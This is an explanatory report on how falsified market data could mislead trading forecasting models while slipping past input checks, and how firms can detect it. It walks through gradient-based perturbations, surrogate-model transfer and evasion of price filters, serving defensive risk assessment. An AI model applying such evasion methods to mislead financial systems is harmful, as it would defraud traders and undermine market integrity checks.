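# Stealth and detectability of adversarial changes to market data in forecasting models with input checks

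## Market data, forecasting models and input checks

In algorithmic trading, computer programs collect stock prices, forecast how they will move over the next seconds or minutes, and send orders based on the forecast. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the most common form of stock trading. The part of the program that produces the forecast is the forecasting model, which trading firms also call an alpha model.

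Forecasts depend on the quality of their data, so many firms use input checks, which are tests applied to incoming data before the model uses them. These range from simple price limits to trained detectors. To mislead the model by falsifying its data, an attacker would have to make a change that passes the check but is still large enough to alter the forecast. Whether such a change exists depends on the model, the check and the stock.

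### From the exchange to the order

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) keeps an order book for each share it lists, which is a list of the buy and sell orders that have not yet been filled or cancelled. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* that each price level has a size, the total number of shares that traders want to buy or sell at that price, and that the exchange typically fills the earliest orders at each level first. When the highest buying price reaches the lowest selling price, a trade takes place and the filled orders leave the book.

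*Limit Order Books* (2010) gives the standard definitions. The bid is the highest price among active buy orders, and the ask is the lowest price among active sell orders. The spread is the gap between the bid and the ask, the mid price is their average, and the tick is the smallest permitted price step. If the bid is $99.99 and the ask is $100.01, the spread is two cents and the mid price is $100.00, although nobody can trade at the mid price at that moment.

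When a buyer accepts the $100.01 offer, news of the trade leaves the exchange by two routes. The first is through a central consolidator. According to NYSE's *Consolidated Tape*, every registered exchange that trades NYSE-listed shares has sent its trades and quotes there since the late 1970s. Mackintosh (2021), in *How the U.S. SIP really works*, counted 16 exchanges behind the American consolidated feed and put the time needed to compile it at 0.015 milliseconds, down from 6 milliseconds a decade earlier. The distance to the customer adds more delay. The second route is the exchange's own direct feed, which, as NYSE notes, can include the shares available at several price levels, or every order, as well as the best bid and ask. Some firms take one of these feeds. Others get their prices from a commercial data vendor or a broker, as in the set-up that Nehemya and colleagues studied. The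 same trade can therefore reach two firms at different times and through different intermediaries, so two unaltered copies of a price may briefly differ.

Inside the firm, a cleaning step removes or holds back records that look wrong, and the program then condenses the rest. A common format is the one-minute record, which has five numbers: the first price of the minute (open), the highest, the lowest, the last (close) and the number of shares traded (volume). Nehemya and colleagues built models that take 25 such records in a row. A preparation step turns the records into 17 inputs, including recent price changes, the spread of prices within each five-minute block and the slope of the trend. The model then forecasts whether the price will rise or fall over the next five minutes. Goldblum and colleagues' models instead take 60 seconds of order-book snapshots, one every hundredth of a second,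 each reduced to a single average price, and forecast the move ten seconds ahead.

Such forecasts are weak individually, and the profit comes from making a great many of them. Goldblum and colleagues remark that profitable models typically beat a simple baseline by only a few percentage points, so many single forecasts are probably close calls.

The forecast then passes to the execution logic, a set of rules that determines what to buy or sell, taking into account trading costs, delays and regulation. Another set of controls applies before the order goes out. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade body, recommends a maximum order size and a limit on how far an order's price may lie from the market. These controls apply to the order, and an order based on a false forecast can pass them because its size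 and price can be ordinary, so protection against falsified data has to come earlier, at the input.

### Returns and volatility

A move of 50 cents is large for a $10 share and trivial for a $1,000 one, so analysts work with returns, that is, proportional changes in price. The one-minute log return is

$$r_j = \ln\frac{P_j}{P_{j-1}}$$

where P with the subscript j is the price at minute j. For small moves it is almost the same as the percentage change: a step from $100.00 to $100.08 is a return of 0.08%. A regular American session runs from 09:30 to 16:00 and yields 389 such returns, the number that *Measuring intraday return-shape geometry with modified Brownian motion* (2026) requires before it counts a day as complete.

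Volatility is the standard deviation of these returns, a measure of how far the price usually moves. The examples that follow assume that the $100 share has a one-minute volatility of 0.08%, or eight cents. This is a reasonable figure, equivalent to a volatility of about 1.6% over a full session if each minute's return is independent of the last (0.08% times the square root of 389).

*Measuring intraday return-shape geometry with modified Brownian motion* examined ten heavily traded American shares and found that the shape of the one-minute return distribution differed from day to day and from share to share. Volatility also changes with the hour, so a price move that would be unusual at one time can be ordinary at another. Any check that compares a new price with "normal" therefore has to define normal for a particular share and time.

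### Why firms check their inputs

Nehemya and colleagues note that some trading systems filter out abnormal changes in fast market data because anomalies can have ordinary causes, including software bugs and mistaken transaction requests. Researchers also clean market data. *Is the diurnal pattern sufficient to explain intraday variation in volatility?* (2026) uses four years of trades in the 30 Dow Jones shares and an S&P 500 fund, cleaned with a published algorithm that the paper describes as standard in its field.

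Market data sometimes fail to arrive. On 15 October 2026, a network fault at a Nasdaq site in New Jersey left intermittent gaps in the data for all of its American stock markets, according to KSL's *Nasdaq reports network disruption, US equities data feeds impacted*. The fault hit both the primary and secondary feeds from that site, and Nasdaq told clients to switch to backup feeds from Chicago. A program that kept using the last price it had received would have been trading on a stale price.

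In July 2026, a genuine trade in South Korea triggered forced liquidations on a derivatives platform that had no effective check on its price data. Herald Business' *Anomalous pre-market trade triggers W80b in forced liquidations* reports that a single share of the chipmaker SK Hynix traded at 1.272 million won, 30% below the previous close, just after a thinly traded pre-market session opened. The price recovered almost at once, but Trade.xyz, the overseas platform, took its reference price from an automated relay that passed the trade on unfiltered. The platform's SK Hynix contract fell by about 17.9%, and its system forcibly closed contracts worth some $57.4 million. No forecasting model was involved and nobody had falsified any data; the mistake was to treat the price of one share as the market price.

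FIA advises that automated trading systems test whether incoming data are reasonable, for instance by checking them against the previous price or the time since the last update. If the data fail the test, the system should alert someone and block orders while staff investigate. But real prices also jump, and a firm that stopped trading at every unusual number would be out of the market when prices move most, so input checks allow for ordinary error. Nehemya and colleagues argue that a falsified price could go unnoticed within that allowance, because a small discrepancy looks like a routine fault in the feed.

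### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, computed to alter the model's output. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classes its use against a finished model as evasion, in which the attacker modifies the data the model receives in operation but not the model itself. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples from which the model learns during training. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which swapping the buy and sell labels on 10% of the training samples raised a price-forecasting model's losses by more than 130%. Poisoning is a separate problem with separate defences, and the subject here is evasion only. The literature does not always separate the two. For example, the same paper lists an attack as poisoning even though it changes only the recent values fed to a fixed linear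 forecasting model, which makes it evasion under NIST's division.

The best-known recipe for an adversarial perturbation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the input, y the correct answer and θ the model's internal parameters. J is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The gradient, written ∇, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input increases, and the sign function keeps only whether that rate is positive or negative. The attacker moves every input by the same small amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction increases the error. The perturbation η is the list of these moves. The result is exact in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the products, but approximate in a neural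 network, because the gradient is accurate only near the starting point.

A linear model with two inputs is small enough to work by hand. Let the inputs be the closing prices of the last two minutes, each written as a percentage above $100. The earlier one has weight −1 and the later one +1, and the model forecasts a rise when the score is positive. (This is a crude momentum rule: if the price has just gone up, expect it to go on rising.) The true closes are $100.05 and then $100.02, so the score is

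$$s = -0.05 + 0.02 = -0.03$$

and the forecast is a fall. Suppose an attacker wants the opposite forecast and may shift each price by at most 0.02%, or two cents. The cost of the answer "fall" goes up when the score goes up, so the signs to use are those of the weights: minus for the earlier price, plus for the later. The falsified closes are $100.03 and $100.04, and the score becomes

$$s' = -0.03 + 0.04 = +0.01$$

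The model now forecasts a rise of one cent instead of a fall of three cents. Both changes are well within the eight cents that this share normally moves in a minute.

An indiscriminate change, made without regard to what the model is sensitive to or what the input checks tolerate, is less likely to flip the forecast. Raising both prices by two cents leaves the score unchanged. Shifting each price by two cents in a random direction has four equally likely outcomes, and only one flips the forecast. The computed change would also have failed to flip the forecast if the true price had fallen by ten cents, because the same two-cent budget would have raised the score only from −0.10 to −0.06.

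With two inputs, randomly chosen signs match the attacker's computed signs one time in four. With 25 inputs, the chance is about one in 34 million. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in a linear model the effect of a computed change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, because every small shift pushes the score the same way, while random shifts tend to cancel. For 25 closing prices with weights of equal magnitude, a computed change moves the score by 25 times the effect of one shift. A random change typically moves it by about 5 times that effect (the square root of 25), and as often in the wrong direction as in the right one.

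Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on images. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range, the error rate of a simple linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A shift that size is large for a price feed, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how small a change to market data would be enough to mislead a forecasting model.

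### Too large to pass, too small to matter

An attacker needs a change that passes the input checks and still alters the forecast. For the $100 share that normally moves 0.08% a minute, a sudden price of $105 is a jump of 5%, about 62 times the normal move, and almost any check would discard it. A random error of 0.02% is a quarter of the normal move and no more than the two-cent gap between bid and ask, so genuine trade prices move by that amount whenever a seller's trade follows a buyer's. The error passes the checks but has almost no effect on the forecast. A computed change of 0.02% is just as small in each price and may pass for the same reason, but it may also flip the forecast, as Nehemya and colleagues found when they compared computed changes of that size with random ones.

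A check that tests each price by itself is unlikely to catch the change when every price is off by two cents, but a check that looks for a pattern in the errors across the whole window might. The change flips the forecast only if the model is sensitive enough to it and the original forecast was close enough to undecided.

Simple changes deserve attention as well as computed ones. NIST describes a study of attempts to get past a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial ones, made with simple tricks such as cropping and blurring and no optimisation. A crude edit to an image can still leave a convincing web page, but a crude edit to a price series has to get past a check that compares numbers.

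The worked example also gave the attacker two advantages that are hard to get in practice. The first was knowing the prices in advance. Market data change by the second, so a perturbation fitted to one set of prices may be useless by the time it is ready. The usual solution is a universal perturbation, a single fixed change computed in advance from past data that alters the model's output on many unseen inputs. It is less precise than a perturbation fitted to specific prices, because the same pattern has to work in both quiet minutes and crashes.

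The other advantage was knowing the model's weights. Trading firms guard their models closely, and an outsider cannot apply the gradient formula directly to a model they can't inspect. An attacker can instead train a surrogate model to do a similar job, compute the perturbation on it, and hope that the perturbation also works on the real target. NIST calls this transferability and reports that it often holds, apparently because different models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between their answers. How well it holds for a given firm depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the firm's model, including the step that turns raw prices into inputs.

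## Listing who could alter the data and from whom they must hide it

The two-cent changes in the worked example have to enter the data somewhere between the exchange and the model, so an assessment starts by listing the places where someone could make such changes. The place determines how many firms receive the altered data and which checks could detect the change.

### Five positions

Nehemya and colleagues consider three attackers, all working between a broker and its customers. An interceptor takes over the connection to one trading program and changes the prices in transit. A dishonest broker falsifies the data it sends to its customers. A compromised broker unknowingly passes on data that an intruder has altered. The interceptor reaches only one program, while false data from a broker reach every trader who relies on that broker. A commercial data vendor could be dishonest or compromised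 in the same way.

Interception requires a connection that an outsider can read and rewrite. *Are You Trading Stocks Securely?* (2018), a report by the security firm IOActive on its tests of retail trading software, found that nine desktop applications (64%) sent some data unencrypted and 11 mobile apps (32%) did not verify the server's identity. Someone who controlled part of the network, such as a public Wi-Fi router, could in some cases have altered the bid or ask price on a customer's screen. The tests ended in July 2018 and excluded high-frequency trading and the internal systems of exchanges and financial institutions, so they are weak evidence about a professional firm with a private line to the exchange.

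Dishonest suppliers also exist outside the research literature. An investor alert from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes complaints that some online platforms for binary options (all-or-nothing bets on a price at a set time) manipulated their software to distort prices and payouts for human customers. In one example, the platform kept extending the countdown on a winning trade until it became a losing one.

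*Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025) describes an attacker later in the data path, who plants malicious code in the software package that runs the model. The code changes the prices after they have passed any filter. NIST lists control of source code and control of a finished model's inputs as separate capabilities.

The fifth attacker, in Goldblum and colleagues' set-up, is a trader who changes the data by placing orders on the exchange, without falsifying anything. The orders appear in the public order book, and the exchange sends the same data to everybody, including the victim.

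| Position | What the attacker can change | Firms that see it | Knowledge needed | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interception of one feed | Any value on that connection, or its time of arrival | One | The data format, a surrogate model, and roughly what the input check tolerates | The firm's input check; a second, independent source. The exchange and supervisor see only the firm's orders |
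| Dishonest broker | Anything it sends to customers | All customers who use its data | As for interception, but the broker also sees how customers' orders respond | Customers' input checks; a second source; a supervisor who compares brokers |
| Compromised broker | Anything the intruder can reach in the broker's outgoing data | All customers who use its data | As for interception, plus a way into the broker's systems | As for a dishonest broker, and also the broker's own staff |
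| Tampering with the firm's software | Prices after the check, the model's prepared inputs, stored records | One, or every firm that installs the same package | Access to the software, which may also expose the model | File verification and code review. An input check or second source upstream cannot see it |
| Trading in the real market | Only what the attacker's own orders can move, from now on | Everyone | A surrogate model and a forecast of how the market will react, plus capital | The exchange and supervisor, from the orders; the input check, if the move is abnormal. A second source shows the same price |

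Access to the data is separate from knowledge of the model. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box when they have little or none, and gray-box in between. Nehemya and colleagues first assume a white-box attacker, then drop that assumption. A broker is somewhere between the two extremes. It chooses what data a customer receives and executes the customer's orders, so it can observe how the program responds, but it sees only the orders that the execution logic produces from the forecasts. Luszczynski argues that the distinction hardly matters for malicious code, because code on the victim's machine can obtain the model's gradients directly.

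An attacker's position also affects how precisely they can shape a change. A live feed delivers each minute's record once. If the model takes 25 records at a time, that record appears in 25 successive windows, one place earlier in each, so a pattern fitted to the first window is misaligned in the next. Nehemya and colleagues tested windows sampled separately, so their results don't show how well one pattern would work through a continuous run of forecasts. Code that runs just before the model avoids this problem because it can alter each window independently.

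### False data and real market states

*The Black Tuesday Attack* (Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "realized" adversarial examples, in which someone has changed the world so that accurate data about it mislead the model, from "unrealized" ones, in which the misleading data are synthetic and correspond to nothing real. To illustrate the first kind, the paper describes a male researcher who wore glasses with coloured spots that made a face-recognition model mistake him for the actress Milla Jovovich, although the photograph was accurate. MITRE's *Physical Environment Access*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the same general route, in which an attacker influences a model at the source of its data.

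Comparing feeds can expose an interceptor who alters the data, but not a trader who moves the market price. If an interceptor changes $100.02 to $100.04 in one feed, every other feed and the exchange's own record still show $100.02. A firm that stores the data it received can find the discrepancy that evening, even if it missed it at the time. If a trader's orders move the price to $100.04, that is the real price, and every feed will show it, however many the firm compares.

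One accident shows how comparing price sources can expose false data. In May 2026, the banking app Revolut briefly showed bitcoin falling from $79,000 to $0.019, which the company blamed on a disruption at an outside provider. According to Protos' *Bitcoin dropped to $0.019 on Revolut today*, neither the exchange Coinbase nor the price site CoinGecko showed such a crash, so checking either would have exposed the error.

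But the second source has to be independent. 9to5Mac's *Nasdaq glitch sets AAPL & other shares to $123.47* (2017) reports that Bloomberg, Google Finance and Yahoo Finance all showed Apple and some 15 other shares at $123.47, which was about 14% below Apple's true price. Outside firms had mistaken test data for live prices, and the error may have appeared on Bloomberg first and spread from there. A trader who checked Google against Yahoo would have found the same wrong price on both. *Suur segadus tehnoloogiahiidude aktsiate hindadega*, a report in the Estonian newspaper Postimees, quotes a Nasdaq spokesman as saying that the data firm FactSet and Nasdaq's own website had the correct prices. Similarly, The Korea Times reported that the October 2026 Nasdaq fault hit the primary and secondary feeds from one site together.

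Nehemya and colleagues propose comparing several brokers' data and discarding mismatches, but they doubt that many traders would do it. An individual would have to pay several brokers, and unaltered feeds also disagree at times. If the $100 share has a bid of $99.99 and an ask of $100.01, two feeds that end the minute at slightly different moments may record different last trades, one at the bid and one at the ask. The resulting two-cent difference is the same size as the attacker's change, so a single mismatch does not show that the data was altered. Repeated mismatches are stronger evidence. If unaltered feeds disagree in one minute out of ten, a 25-minute window will contain two or three mismatches on average, whereas an attacker who shifts every closing price by two cents will produce them in nearly every minute. A very fast trading program may not have time for this comparison. Nehemya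 and colleagues suggest that supervisors, who are under less time pressure, compare many brokers' data offline when they see unexplained behaviour in the market.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined 15 academic designs for trading agents built on large language models. None described both checking where information came from and comparing it across sources before the agent acted on it. They also point out that an attacker may delay true information instead of forging it. A delayed price was once a real market price, so it may pass a test of its size, but it would fail a timestamp check or a comparison with a current feed.

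An attacker who moves the real price by trading leaves a record of orders. The exchange can see who placed them, and a supervisor can ask why. Hofweber and colleagues think detection would still be hard because a group of investors could split the trades among themselves. They concede, however, that a series of trades aimed at one particular price might reveal the plan. Goldblum and colleagues note that some of their computed orders resemble spoofing, the illegal practice of placing orders to fake supply or demand, often with the intention of cancelling them. They suggest that computed orders may be harder to spot than hand-made ones, but they didn't test this against a supervisor's surveillance system.

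False data can also change the real price. If a compromised broker makes many customers' programs forecast a rise and buy, the real price may go up. The other feeds then move toward the false one, so a comparison made a few minutes later would understate the original discrepancy. The broker's stored records would still show that the false data came before the real rise.

### Tampering after the check

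An input check examines data at one point in the program. If malicious code alters the data after that point, the check has examined only the true prices, so making it stricter does not help. Comparing feeds fails for the same reason. The code need not change prices. *TradeTrap* (2025), a study of trading agents built on language models, lists the program's stored positions and order history among the things an attacker could change. A program with a false record of its holdings can make the wrong trades even when its forecast is good.

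The useful defences are those of ordinary software security. Luszczynski recommends that whoever installs the package compare its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the files, with the one the developers supplied. This would detect changes an outsider made after release, but not malicious code added by a member of the development team, because that code would already be in the fingerprinted files. Luszczynski sees code review as the only clear remedy for insider changes. A firm could also rerun a sample of past forecasts from the stored raw data on a separate, clean machine. Different results would suggest that something had changed between the feed and the model.

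### What the attacker wants

An attacker who wants the forecast to point in a chosen direction, say upward, can plan to profit from the trades that follow. Luszczynski remarks that an attacker who only wants the forecast to be wrong has a less obvious way to gain. That attacker also has to know the right answer, which lies in the future. Goldblum and colleagues call their own any-error attack unrealistic partly for this reason and use it only to study how sensitive the models are. The nearest practical substitute is to reverse whatever the model would have forecast. If a model is right 55% of the time about rises and falls, reversing every forecast would leave it right 45% of the time.

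The two aims also need different measures of success. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of rises and falls, and an attack makes the model forecast a rise every time. The attack produces the intended direction in 100% of cases, but only 50% of the forecasts are wrong.

Both aims require stealth, because a forecast changes nothing if the firm has already thrown out the data behind it. An attacker who wants to stop the firm from trading does not need stealth. NIST classes this aim as an availability breakdown, separate from the integrity violations that produce wrong answers. Where a failed check blocks orders, as FIA's guide recommends, the attacker can stop trading by setting off the alarm. The sudden price of $105 that was useless for misleading the model would work here, and an interceptor could also cut the connection. The attacker may still want to hide their identity, but has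 no reason to hide that the data are wrong. A low alarm rate is therefore no evidence of safety against this aim, and the harm a false alarm can do depends on the firm's rules for halting trading.

### Access from one position, invisibility from another

An assessment goes wrong when it gives one attacker the advantages of two positions that no single attacker holds. Hofweber and colleagues do this when they cite Nehemya and colleagues' success against shares in the S&P 500 as evidence that real trades could mislead forecasts of a whole stock index. Nehemya's attacker edited numbers in a data feed, which cost nothing per share, produced exactly the intended change, and provoked no reaction from other traders. Someone who moves the real price by the same 0.02% has to pay for the trades, and other traders may push the price back. The feed experiment supports the claim that small changes can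 mislead such models, but not that a trader could make those changes.

*Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (2020) makes a similar assumption. It describes a trader who manipulates a share's price only by buying and selling the share, and it uses the size of the price change as a proxy for both the cost and the visibility of the attack. It measures that size as a distance between the true and altered input prices, with each change taken relative to its price. This measure is sensible for someone editing a data feed, but for a trader the same small change may be cheap in one share and very expensive in another, depending on how many orders must be filled before the price moves. A supervisor also looks at the orders as well as the price.

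A paper can also test a check that its attacker doesn't need to pass. Luszczynski tests whether a detector can tell altered prices from real ones, but the malicious code in the same paper acts after any such detector would have run. The test is relevant to an attacker who alters the data feed, but those changes could be found by comparing the prices with another source. The model uses daily prices, which the attack in that test may change by up to 2% of the share's median price, and anyone can look up yesterday's closing price elsewhere.

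Claims about how many traders an attack can reach, like claims about how well it can hide, are easily applied to the wrong attacker. Nehemya and colleagues warn that misled trading programs could set off a cascade through the market. That is conceivable if a large broker sends false data to all its customers, but much less so if an interceptor has reached only one of them.

A good safeguard is to write down what the attacker cannot do. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of false news fed to trading agents, assumes an attacker who does not know the agent's model, cannot access its code, does not control the major news agencies and has no capital or market power of their own. It also lists the attacks it excludes, including spoofing and compromising a news agency. For market data, the entries would state that an interceptor cannot alter a second feed or the exchange's record, and that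 a trader cannot change past prices.

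## Setting the input checks and deciding what follows an alarm

A sensible trading program runs the quick input checks on single records first, then the tests that need recent prices, and last those that need other feeds or a trained detector. The firm has to choose a threshold for nearly every test and decide what its program does when a price crosses it, and both choices cost money even if nobody attacks.

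### Format, time stamps and fixed limits

The simplest tests reject impossible records. In a one-minute record the high is never below the close, so these tests would reject a record in which an attacker raised the close from $100.02 to $100.04 but left the high at $100.03. Such a test catches careless edits and software faults, but not an attacker who also raises the high.

A program can use time stamps to detect old and missing data. It can compare each record's time stamp with its own clock and reject records that are too old. To find missing data, Quantpedia's *Working with High-Frequency Tick Data*, a practitioner's guide, suggests flagging any gap between records that is more than three standard deviations from the average.

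But a strict rule about the order or spacing of time stamps can reject genuine data. Brownlees and Gallo (2006), in *Financial Econometric Analysis at Ultra–High Frequency*, studied NYSE records from the early 2000s, when the exchange stamped trades to the nearest second and people on the trading floor still handled many of them. Several trades often had the same time stamp but different prices. A rule that accepted one trade per time stamp would have discarded about 41% of General Electric's trade records for April 2002. Strict rules can still reject good data from modern feeds, although their clocks are finer.

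The next check is a fixed limit, such as a rule that rejects any price more than 20% from the previous close. This rule would have caught the bitcoin price of $0.019 on Revolut and the single SK Hynix trade at 30% below the previous close. It would have missed Apple's false price of $123.47 in the Nasdaq test-data incident of 3 July 2017, because that price was only about 14% too low. WatersTechnology's *Data Error Hits Nasdaq Tech Stocks on Key Finance Websites* reported that the incident affected 24 securities.

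A check that accepted prices only during trading hours would have done better, because it would have ignored all the false prices. Corvo (2017), in *Market Data Glitch Shows Tech Companies’ Stock Prices Crashing*, put them at around 18:30, long after the market had closed early for a holiday, and Nasdaq confirmed that no trades had taken place at $123.47. Nasdaq sends out such test data every day, according to Bloomberg's *Nasdaq Stocks Show Wild Swings; Exchange Cites Third Parties* (2017).

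Fixed limits also reject accurate data. When a company splits each share into two, the price halves overnight and falls outside limits based on the old close. Brownlees and Gallo list six consecutive quotes for General Electric from March 2002, five with asking prices between $37.71 and $37.90 and one with an asking price of $75.40. The $75.40 quote may have been a real offer that the seller never expected anyone to take. If so, it was recorded correctly but was useless for estimating the share's value.

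Volume is harder to test than price because a plausible price lies close to the last one, while the number of shares traded can vary widely from one trade to the next. Brownlees and Gallo know of no special method for cleaning volumes. They suggest judging a volume by whether the price of the same trade is plausible, and also using general statistical tests for outliers. A forecasting model's volume inputs are therefore less well protected than its price inputs.

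### Deviation from recent trades

A limit of 20% is far too wide for a share that normally moves 0.08% a minute. Brownlees and Gallo propose a rule that takes its scale from the surrounding trades. It keeps trade number i if

$$|p_i - \bar p_i(k)| < 3\,s_i(k) + \gamma$$

and removes it otherwise. Here p with the subscript i is the price of the trade. The barred p is the average of k neighbouring trades on the same day, after trimming 10% of them at the extremes, and s is the standard deviation of those neighbours. The constant γ is a small allowance, set at a multiple of the tick. Without it, a run of identical prices would make s zero and the rule would reject the next one-cent move.

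Suppose the neighbouring trades in the $100 share average $100.00 with a standard deviation of one cent, and γ is two cents. The rule then keeps any trade priced less than five cents from that average. It removes a trade at $100.06 but keeps one altered from $100.00 to $100.02.

Brownlees and Gallo tested the rule on about 362,000 General Electric trades and found that the number removed depended more on the allowance, γ, than on the number of neighbours, k. With 60 neighbours, an allowance of two cents removed 647 trades and one of six cents removed 302. With the allowance kept at two cents, raising the number of neighbours from 40 to 80 only reduced the number removed from 659 to 638. They chose 60 neighbours and two cents by looking at charts of the cleaned prices, because they had no list of the trades that were really wrong. A firm that tunes such a rule on its own historical data has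 no such list either.

Removing a few records can change the data considerably. Removing the 647 trades, 0.18% of the records, cut the number of price moves of ten cents or more from 1,122 to 844. If the removed trades were all errors, about a quarter of the apparent moves were false, but if some were genuine, the cleaning erased real moves that a forecasting model might have used.

The rule cannot run live as published because about half of each trade's neighbours have not happened yet. Suppose a share jumps from $100.00 to $100.10 on news and stays there. If half of its neighbours are at each price, the first trade at the new level is five cents from their average, and the standard deviation is also about five cents. The rule allows a difference of 17 cents, so it keeps the trade. A live version that uses only earlier trades still has an average of $100.00 and a tolerance of five cents,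 so it rejects the same trade.

What happens next depends on whether rejected prices still enter the window of 60 trades. If they do, the standard deviation grows, and the live rule rejects the first four trades at $100.10 and accepts the fifth. A faulty feed that repeats the same wrong price would get through in the same way. If rejected prices stay out of the window, the faulty feed remains blocked, but so does the genuine new price until someone resets the check.

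This dilemma is less common in real markets than it appears from one-minute prices. *Fact or friction* (2026), a study of trade-by-trade data, finds that researchers often mistake bursts of volatility for jumps and that true jumps are rare. Most large moves probably pass through intermediate prices, which a check on every trade can track. If a check uses only each minute's closing price, the same move can look like a sudden gap.

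### Other sources and related assets

Comparing independent feeds can expose even a small alteration if it persists, but it can't expose an error that reaches every feed, as the one on 3 June 2024 did.

The Consolidated Tape Association, which oversees the consolidated feed for NYSE-listed shares, also publishes price bands for each share, which are set around a recent average price and meant to prevent trades outside them. In a statement quoted by The Stack (2024), the association said it had a problem with the bands between 09:30 and 10:27 that morning, possibly because of new software. The faulty bands triggered trading halts in up to 40 symbols, according to the exchange's statement in Fox Business' *NYSE technical trading glitch hits Berkshire Hathaway, others* (2024). Interactive Brokers' *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024) reports that at about 09:50 Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares fell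 within seconds from about $622,000 to about $185. Pringle (2024) reported that trades by investors who had bought at the discounted price would be cancelled.

The exchange had reported these prices, so a second feed would have confirmed them. A fixed limit would have rejected them, and so would a comparison with Berkshire's class B shares. One class A share converts into 1,500 class B shares, so a class A price of $185 implies a class B price of about 12 cents. Unless the class B shares had collapsed too, the mismatch would have indicated an error.

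Few pairs of assets have such an exact link; more often, a share tends to move with its market or industry. If the correlation between the $100 share and an index is 0.6, the index explains 36% of the variance of the share's returns, and the unexplained part has a standard deviation of 6.4 cents a minute instead of eight. A two-cent change is still less than a third of that standard deviation.

The comparison works much better against an attacker who alters many shares at once. If a broker raises the prices of all the shares in an index by 0.02%, the basket of shares becomes 0.02% more expensive than a fund that holds the same basket. Adding up the prices largely cancels small timing errors in individual shares but preserves the common shift. This check requires a fund price from a feed that the attacker does not control.

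### Forecast residuals and autoencoders

A residual check predicts the next value and raises an alarm when the observed value is too far from the prediction. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, built one for hourly electricity consumption. Their model uses 84 hours of data to forecast the next 12, so it forecasts each hour several times. The check averages those forecasts and measures how far the reported consumption is from the average.

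Electricity demand follows daily routines, and the model predicted it with an average error of about 6.5%. Share prices are much harder to predict. If a forecast explains 1% of the variance of one-minute returns, the residuals have 99.5% of the standard deviation of the returns (the square root of 0.99). A residual check on the $100 share is then almost the same as testing whether the price moved more than usual.

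If an attacker has been shifting prices for several minutes, the model forecasts from the shifted prices, and the next false price can agree with the forecast. The check is therefore most likely to raise an alarm when the alteration begins or ends.

Anand and Pappas tested a second check, an autoencoder, which is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Theirs compressed each stretch of electricity data into two numbers. An autoencoder trained on ordinary data rebuilds ordinary patterns well and unusual ones badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as an alarm score.

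An autoencoder can detect an odd combination of prices even when each price is unremarkable, which the earlier tests on single prices cannot do. It can also raise an alarm at a genuine pattern that was absent from its training data. It probably works less well on minute-by-minute returns than on electricity demand, because the returns are mostly noise that two numbers cannot reproduce. The error on untouched data would already be large, and a two-cent alteration would add little to it. Nehemya and colleagues also object that a complex detector takes computing time, which a very fast trading program may not have.

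### How many alarms a threshold produces

The usual way to set a threshold is to choose a tolerable false alarm rate and find the score that untouched data exceed at that rate. Anand and Pappas explain that a low threshold produces too many false alarms, while a high one lets larger attacks through. Their autoencoder check raised four to five false alarms a month, and their residual check raised two to three a year.

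Those are modest numbers for one customer's hourly electricity data, but a firm that checks 500 shares every minute of a 390-minute session tests 195,000 records a day. If the electricity checks run once an hour, their false alarm rates are about 0.6% and 0.03%. At those rates, the trading firm would get roughly 1,200 and 55 false alarms a day. A rate of 1%, which sounds strict, would produce 1,950.

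Real attacks would be hard to find among the false alarms. If an attacker alters one share's data for 25 minutes and the check flags 12 of those minutes, only 12 of the firm's 1,962 alarms that day, or 0.6%, are real.

The obvious remedy is a higher threshold, but how high it should be depends on how often extreme moves occur. If one-minute returns follow a normal distribution, the probability of a move larger than five standard deviations in either direction is about 0.00006%. One stock would have such a minute about once in 4,500 trading days, or 18 years. Financial returns have heavier tails, meaning that very large moves are much more common. They are often modelled with a Student t distribution instead. With three degrees of freedom and the same variance, this distribution gives a probability of about 0.32%, so the same stock would have such a minute more than once a day.

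| Assumed distribution of one-minute returns | Five-standard-deviation minutes, one share | Five-standard-deviation minutes, 500 shares | Threshold for one false alarm a day across 500 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | One in 4,500 days | One in nine days | 4.6 standard deviations, or 37 cents on the $100 share |
| Student t, three degrees of freedom | 1.3 a day | About 630 a day | 44 standard deviations, or about $3.50 on the $100 share |

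The two distributions have the same volatility, so a firm that measures only volatility cannot tell which one fits its data. If it assumes a normal distribution and the true distribution is closer to the other one, it gets hundreds of alarms a day instead of the expected rate of about one a week or fewer. Three degrees of freedom is also an assumption, so a firm would do better to count how often its own shares crossed a proposed threshold in past data. It would need a long history because minutes with such crossings are rare.

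Quantpedia warns that inexperienced analysts tend to set thresholds too tight and remove valid data that looks irregular. Data filtered this way would contain few periods of extreme volatility, so a model trained on it could forecast poorly in the next one.

### Thresholds that adapt

Volatility clusters, meaning that high or low volatility tends to persist from one minute to the next, so a fixed threshold is wrong most of the time. A limit of 40 cents for the $100 share is five standard deviations on an ordinary day. If volatility triples, that limit is only 1.7 standard deviations, and the share would set off the alarm in about 37 of 390 minutes even if returns were normally distributed. Other shares would probably do the same, since news that makes one share volatile often affects the rest.

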